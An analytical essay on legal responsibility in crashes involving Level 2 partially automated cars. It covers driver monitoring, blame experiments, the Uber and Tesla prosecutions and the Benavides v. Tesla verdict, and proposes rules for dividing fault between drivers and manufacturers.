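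If the driver ignores a warning from the monitoring system, the duty of care passes to them, but only after the same ten-second safe harbor that follows a takeover request, according to AutoVision News.

Protecting the driver from blame for ten seconds is harder to justify at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 3 driver was allowed to look away, while a Level 2 driver who gets an attention warning has usually already failed to supervise the car. The better argument for the rule is that it gives the manufacturer, which is liable for those ten seconds, a good reason to make the car slow down. The car relies on the driver's supervision, and the monitoring system has detected that nobody is watching.

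The duty to intervene has no time limit, and it is unclear whether it depends on what the driver actually knew or on what a watchful driver would have known. If only actual knowledge counts, a driver who misses a stopped lorry while looking at a phone can use not having seen it as a defence. If courts apply the watchful-driver test, almost every inattentive driver will be at fault, and the ten seconds after a warning will protect hardly anyone. One solution would be to apply the watchful-driver test except during those ten seconds, when only what the driver actually saw would count.

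### Limitations and misbehaviours

How the automation fails also affects what a supervisor should know to do. Koopman separates *limitations*, which are predictable boundaries that a driver understands and can comfortably handle, from *misbehaviours*, which an ordinary driver cannot be expected to correct. Some limitations fall between the two because they are hard for drivers to recognise.

| Type of failure | Koopman's example | Can an ordinary driver prepare for it? |
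|---|---|---|
| Clear limitation | The car never responds to traffic lights | Yes, by dealing with every light |
| Obscure limitation | The car recognises vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones | Not easily |
| Limitation of degree | The car needs visible lane markings, or does not work in fog | Only roughly, so the car should detect the limit itself |
| Misbehaviour | The car suddenly swerves, accelerates or brakes | No |

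Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows to stop at all of them. He would treat misbehaviours as design defects, along with any limitation that an ordinary supervisor could not reasonably handle. A warning that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" does not help much, because the driver still does not know what to look for.

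Whether a supervising driver can be blamed must depend on what drivers know about the system rather than what its engineers know. Ford knew that the cruise control in the two BlueCruise crashes would not slow for some stationary vehicles at high speed, but to a driver, the car not slowing would have looked like a sudden failure.

A driver can also learn from experience to expect a failure that would otherwise be a surprise. Walter Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, steered into a motorway barrier. He had previously told family members that the car veered towards that spot. A driver who has seen this happen has a reason to take the wheel before reaching the same place, although the car is still defective.

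### Whom people blame

Many of these cases would go to a jury, and experiments suggest that people readily blame the driver. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was a person or a machine. But when a person and a machine both made mistakes, they put less blame on the machine.

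In a typical Level 2 crash, the automation makes a mistake and the supervisor fails to correct it, so this result suggests that juries will treat the automation leniently. Awad and colleagues concluded that national safety rules might be needed because jury verdicts alone might not make these cars safe.

Their scenarios did not say how difficult it was for the person to intervene. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences to find out whether that matters. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose car drives itself well for a long time, meets a situation it cannot handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. Beforehand, Robyn was doing one of these things:

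- watching the road
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- briefly thinking about dinner
- reading the news for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday

Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware Robyn was, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the crash.

Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the situation and less able to take over, but this did not lead them to blame Robyn less, or to blame the car or the manufacturer more. Beckers and colleagues estimate that the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below Robyn's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. Robyn received somewhat more blame when distracted than when watching the road. Participants did not clearly distinguish between choosing to read the news and daydreaming unintentionally.

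Beckers and colleagues call the result a *culpability gap*, in which the driver gets most of the blame despite having little ability to change the outcome. They argue that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car.

That standard is too simple. A drunk driver is less able to avoid a crash than a sober one but deserves more blame, because they chose to drive after drinking. The same reasoning applies to a Level 2 driver who chooses to read the news. It applies much less to daydreaming, which people do not choose and often do not notice. The participants' harsh judgment of Robyn, who was daydreaming, is therefore the best evidence of unfair blame.

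Many participants justified their ratings by saying that Robyn had chosen to use the automation and should have known what it required. This is reasonable if drivers know how hard supervising is, but Beckers and colleagues suspect that most don't. The few participants who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, gave the driver less of the responsibility.

A real jury might reach a different view after hearing from an expert on attention. The participants heard no such evidence. Their median age was 25, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove partially automated cars. The stories also included a request to take over. Without one, people might be more forgiving, or they might conclude that Robyn should have been watching.

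### The moral crumple zone

Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone*, in which the human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, helps explain these results. Elish developed it from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of these accidents focused on the operators' errors, even though control was spread across people, machines and management decisions.

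This can happen without anyone intending it. Koopman makes the stronger accusation on the podcast that some organisations know their equipment will malfunction and plan to blame whoever is nearby. That may be true in particular cases, but showing it requires evidence about the company, such as internal documents. Elish's idea only requires that the operator had little control.

It also does not excuse an operator who saw the danger, had time to brake and knew that the car would not brake itself. That operator had real control and can fairly be blamed.

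Automation may also make drivers feel less responsible. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people had a weaker sense of causing an outcome as automation increased. People who do not feel they caused something are less willing to accept responsibility for it, but the law still holds a Level 2 driver accountable.

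In their experiment, 24 people overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a simulated two-way road. Each person did eight drives with automated steering, and in every one the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In half of the drives, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In the others, the automation gave the driver full control once they turned the wheel firmly enough. After each drive, participants rated how responsible they had felt, whether they had enough control and whether the car had understood their intentions.

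The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants' comments suggested that their control also felt less meaningful when the wheel resisted them, and more meaningful when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go.

A driver can react in time and still lose a moment struggling against the steering, so a court assigning blame should ask how easily the driver could take control from the car, as well as how quickly the driver acted. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in real crashes. The participants came from one university community, could not brake and knew that the automation might fail, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring control. If drivers feel less responsible, designers have another reason to keep them involved, but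 the feeling alone does not excuse the drivers.

### Two criminal cases

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the safety driver to prevent this kind of crash. The official account was that a phone had distracted the driver. According to Koopman, the driver said the distraction was a phone the company required them to use, not personal entertainment.

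Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser felony and received probation.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises the police for relying entirely on data about people driving conventional cars. It argues that supervisors perform worse than drivers, and that Uber made the problem worse by cutting the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. This is a good argument that Uber shared the fault, but it less clearly excuses the safety driver. If the driver was watching a television programme, they had neglected the one job they were paid to do. If they were checking a screen for Uber, the company had given them two jobs they could not do at once. Because the driver pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide which account was true.

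The driver in the California case, Kevin Aziz Riad, was an ordinary owner. In December 2019 his Tesla, using Autopilot, came off a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest and also avoided prison.

Widen and Koopman write in Jurist that the prosecutors in both cases ignored automation complacency as an excuse, although it may have contributed to the lenient sentences. Complacency should carry more weight in a criminal court than in a civil one. Criminal negligence generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and a lapse that most people would eventually make is hard to describe that way. But Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights in 2019. In Koopman's terms this was a clear limitation, and a driver leaving a motorway could be expected to look for a red light.

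### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami reached the most important civil verdict so far, over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

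McGee admitted being inattentive and had settled separately with the victims. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, particularly because pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored them poorly and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

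The verdict shows that a jury can put most of the blame on a distracted driver and still find the manufacturer at fault. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, so it is too early to say that juries in general have changed their minds. The victims in Florida were also unusually sympathetic, since they were not in the car and had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. A driver who sues over their own injuries has a harder case.

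Some drivers may never get a jury trial because they agreed to private arbitration with the manufacturer. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo could sue Tesla in open court because they were not its customers and had made no such agreement. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that forced arbitration reduces what an injury costs the manufacturer and limits public discussion of possible defects.

### Should the manufacturer share the fault?

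Before the Florida verdict, Robertson (2024) argued in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that manufacturers were wrong to put all the responsibility on drivers. American product liability law already lets a court hold the manufacturer liable and then reduce the damages for the driver's share of the fault. Robertson thinks this is also fairer, because the driver and the automation drive together and courts should judge them as a system.

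Robertson argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort or expense. On a particular trip, that may well be the driver, who can simply put the phone away. Across hundreds of thousands of cars, it is more likely to be the manufacturer, which can improve the monitoring through a software update and knows that some of its customers will always be careless. The argument therefore supports dividing liability between the two.

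Manufacturers have also long known that supervising drivers can stop paying attention. In 2013 Google let employees commute in cars with an experimental motorway system and filmed them. One worked on a laptop, another put on make-up, and a third slept for 27 minutes at 60 mph. Nobody crashed, but Google decided the risk was too great and gave up on systems that needed a supervising driver.

Marketing can make the overconfidence worse, and a company that encourages people to trust a system can't easily argue that trusting it was entirely their fault. Robertson uses researcher Liza Dixon's term *autonowashing* for exaggerated claims about what a car can do by itself. A 2016 Tesla video opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had staged the video and that drivers had taken control several times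 during filming.

The case for holding the driver responsible starts from the choices that only the driver can make. An opinion article in Automotive Testing Technology International objects to an NTSB report that concentrated on the manufacturer even though the driver had been distracted, had relied too much on the automation and had used it where it was not meant to work. The article asks why a manufacturer should have to protect people from their own shortcomings. (It also describes the car as Level 3. If that were right, the driver would have been allowed to look away, so the argument only makes sense at Level 2.)

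Practical reasons support the article's view. A driver who knows they will be liable has an extra reason to pay attention, and their insurer can pay a victim without a long argument about software. Product liability claims are much harder, and *Driving Uncertainty*, in the Michigan Technology Law Review, calls them "unpromising" for people injured by partially automated cars. The Florida case took more than six years from the crash to the verdict.

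These are good reasons to keep the driver liable to the victim, but not to treat the driver as the only one at fault. The insurer could pay the victim quickly and then recover part of the money from the manufacturer, as British law already allows when a car is lawfully driving itself.

Carmakers accept that the car should respond when the driver stops paying attention. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American industry's main trade group, says in its published principles that a Level 2 car should take corrective action if the driver ignores escalating warnings, for example by increasing the gap to the car ahead or coming to a safe stop. It also says that designers of driver monitoring should consider how people might misuse the system. A manufacturer that followed neither principle would have trouble arguing that the misuse was not its responsibility.

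The principles are voluntary, however. Brooks (2026) told a House committee that Level 2 cars had been involved in far more American deaths and injuries over the past decade than Level 3 to 5 cars combined, and asked for federal programmes to include Level 2 cars. Until regulators set a standard for effective monitoring, each court has to decide whether a particular car's monitoring was good enough.

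### A sudden swerve

Suppose that a Level 2 car is in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking. The driver is watching the road with their hands on the wheel. Without warning, the car swerves with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second, per second. It reaches the marking in

*√(2 × 0.85 ÷ 3)* = 0.75 seconds.

Even an attentive driver might only be starting to react at that point. In Koopman's terms, this is a misbehaviour by the car, and the driver should not be at fault if it immediately hits something in the next lane.

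A supervising driver may be to blame if the danger lasts long enough for them to respond. In November 2022 a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge moved suddenly into the far left lane and stopped. Eight cars collided and nine people were injured. According to Robertson, the driver said Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had malfunctioned. A car that brakes from 90 km/h at 5 m/s² takes five seconds to stop, which may be long enough for an attentive driver to press the accelerator. But a reasonable driver might spend some of that time wondering whether the car has detected something they missed, so a court should be slow to blame a driver for hesitating.

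Knowledge of earlier faults should count against whoever had it. US regulators received 354 complaints about unexpected braking by Teslas over nine months in 2021 and 2022. These complaints put the manufacturer on notice, but an owner who had never experienced the problem had no particular reason to expect it.

### A sleeping driver and a fooled sensor

In December 2022, German police spent about 15 minutes trying to stop a Tesla travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway. The driver had reclined the seat and appeared to be asleep. Police found a weight of the kind people attach to the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

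A driver who deliberately defeats the system that would have woken them deserves a large share of the blame if the car hits someone, even though they could do nothing at the moment of the crash. Widen and Koopman's rule on effective monitoring would need an exception for this case. Otherwise, a driver could disable the monitoring and then argue that it had been ineffective. Britain's immunity for users of self-driving cars already excludes people who tamper with the vehicle.

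The manufacturer may also be to blame. Koopman points out that people have been fooling steering sensors for years, so a manufacturer that still relies only on such a sensor has ignored a foreseeable problem. The injured person should be able to claim against both the driver and the manufacturer. If the driver claims, the court should reduce the damages heavily.

If the driver had instead fallen asleep without cheating, and a camera pointed at their face had failed to detect it, they might still be at fault for driving when tired. But the manufacturer should bear a larger share of the blame, because the safeguard it promised did not work.

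### An ignored alert and a crash at 8 seconds

Suppose a driver is typing a message when the car sounds an attention warning. They do not look up, and 8 seconds later the car hits a stationary vehicle. Under ordinary American law, the driver is plainly at fault. Under Widen and Koopman's ten-second rule, the duty has not yet passed to the driver, and they never saw the vehicle, so they may owe nothing. The people in the other vehicle could still recover damages from the manufacturer, because a careful human driver would have braked.

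That outcome is too generous to the driver, who should not have been typing. A better version of the rule would hold the manufacturer responsible for how the car drove during the ten seconds, but would also let a court fault a Level 2 driver for looking away in the first place. The manufacturer could not use the warning to shift all of the blame, and drivers would have no reason to think they could ignore the road without blame for the first ten seconds.

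The San Antonio crash shows another difficulty with timing. At impact, well over ten seconds had passed since the car's first warning, but only eight since its second. The driver had looked up briefly between the warnings, which was enough to meet the monitoring system's requirement.

The law would need to specify how long a driver must watch the road to cancel a warning. If drivers had no way to cancel it, someone who responded properly could still lose their protection a few seconds later, but if any glance were enough, a driver could stay protected indefinitely by looking up now and then. Euro NCAP's two seconds would be a sensible starting point, since a fifth of a second is clearly not enough.

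### An attentive driver who expected the car to brake

A supervising driver can be watching the road, see a stopped car and wait for the automation to deal with it, as 21 drivers did in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues. Such a driver cannot be blamed for inattention, and a monitoring system would have no reason to warn them.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake can use up most of the time available to intervene. At 120 km/h, a car that normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², must start braking about 185 metres from the obstacle. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² needs about 79 metres. The driver first has reason to worry when the usual braking does not begin, which leaves only 106 metres, or 3.2 seconds, before even an emergency stop is too late. If they need two seconds to move a foot to the brake and press it, they have little more than one second to decide that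 the car has failed.

A driver who knew that the car did not respond to stationary vehicles should have acted sooner and deserves much of the blame. If the manual mentioned the limitation but the car had stopped for every queue the driver had met, the blame is more evenly divided, since the manufacturer should expect people to learn from experience. If the limitation was undisclosed, as with Ford's cruise control, the manufacturer should bear most of the blame.

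Waiting can still harm the person in the stopped car, and a court may find that the driver was careless for waiting so long. But the court should base that finding on what the driver had learned to expect from this car, not on the assumption that anyone who saw the obstacle must have known they had to brake.

### Monitoring records as evidence

Whenever someone blames a Level 2 crash on inattention, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected that the driver was not paying enough attention and, if it did, whether the car did anything to reduce the risk. A "no" to either question counts against the manufacturer. Courts will increasingly have records of where the driver was looking and when the car gave warnings, and good records make both questions much easier to answer.

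A manufacturer and a driver can each use the same driving record to blame the other. Carrier Management (2017) reported on the NTSB's investigation of a 2016 crash that killed a driver using Autopilot. During a 37-minute part of the trip, the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds, mostly for a few seconds after a warning. A manufacturer would say that this driver ignored the instructions. The driver's family could reply that the car kept driving despite having evidence of this for more than half an hour.

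Counts of warnings are especially easy to misread. Mueller and colleagues found an average warning rate for a hands-on system that works out to about 20 an hour at motorway speed. If a prosecutor told a jury that the defendant had received 20 warnings in the hour before a crash, an ordinary user of the system would sound exceptionally reckless, so the jury would also need to hear how many warnings other drivers get.

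Records can also wrongly show that a driver was attentive, as Ford's did in San Antonio. If sunglasses interfere with a sensor, it might record an attentive driver as inattentive. Courts should therefore treat a label such as "attentive" as the software's estimate, and look at the underlying images or gaze data where they exist.

The records also don't show why a driver did nothing. NTSB (2026) found no braking or steering at all by the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes. That record could come from a driver who never saw the hazard or from one who was waiting for the car to brake.

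Access to crash data may matter as much as its accuracy. For years Tesla said it did not have key data from the Key Largo crash, and the victims' side obtained it only after an independent expert recovered it. Most drivers facing a criminal charge or a modest claim could not afford such an expert. No federal rule requires Level 2 cars to record how the automation behaved, so a driver may face detailed evidence of their own lapses and have very little evidence of the automation's errors.

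Monitoring records are therefore likely to protect attentive drivers only if drivers can get them and they cover the automation as thoroughly as the person. At a minimum, they should include the driver's gaze, every warning, the car's response to it, and any steering or braking by the driver or the system. A law that lets a court blame a supervising driver based on such a record should give that driver the full record.
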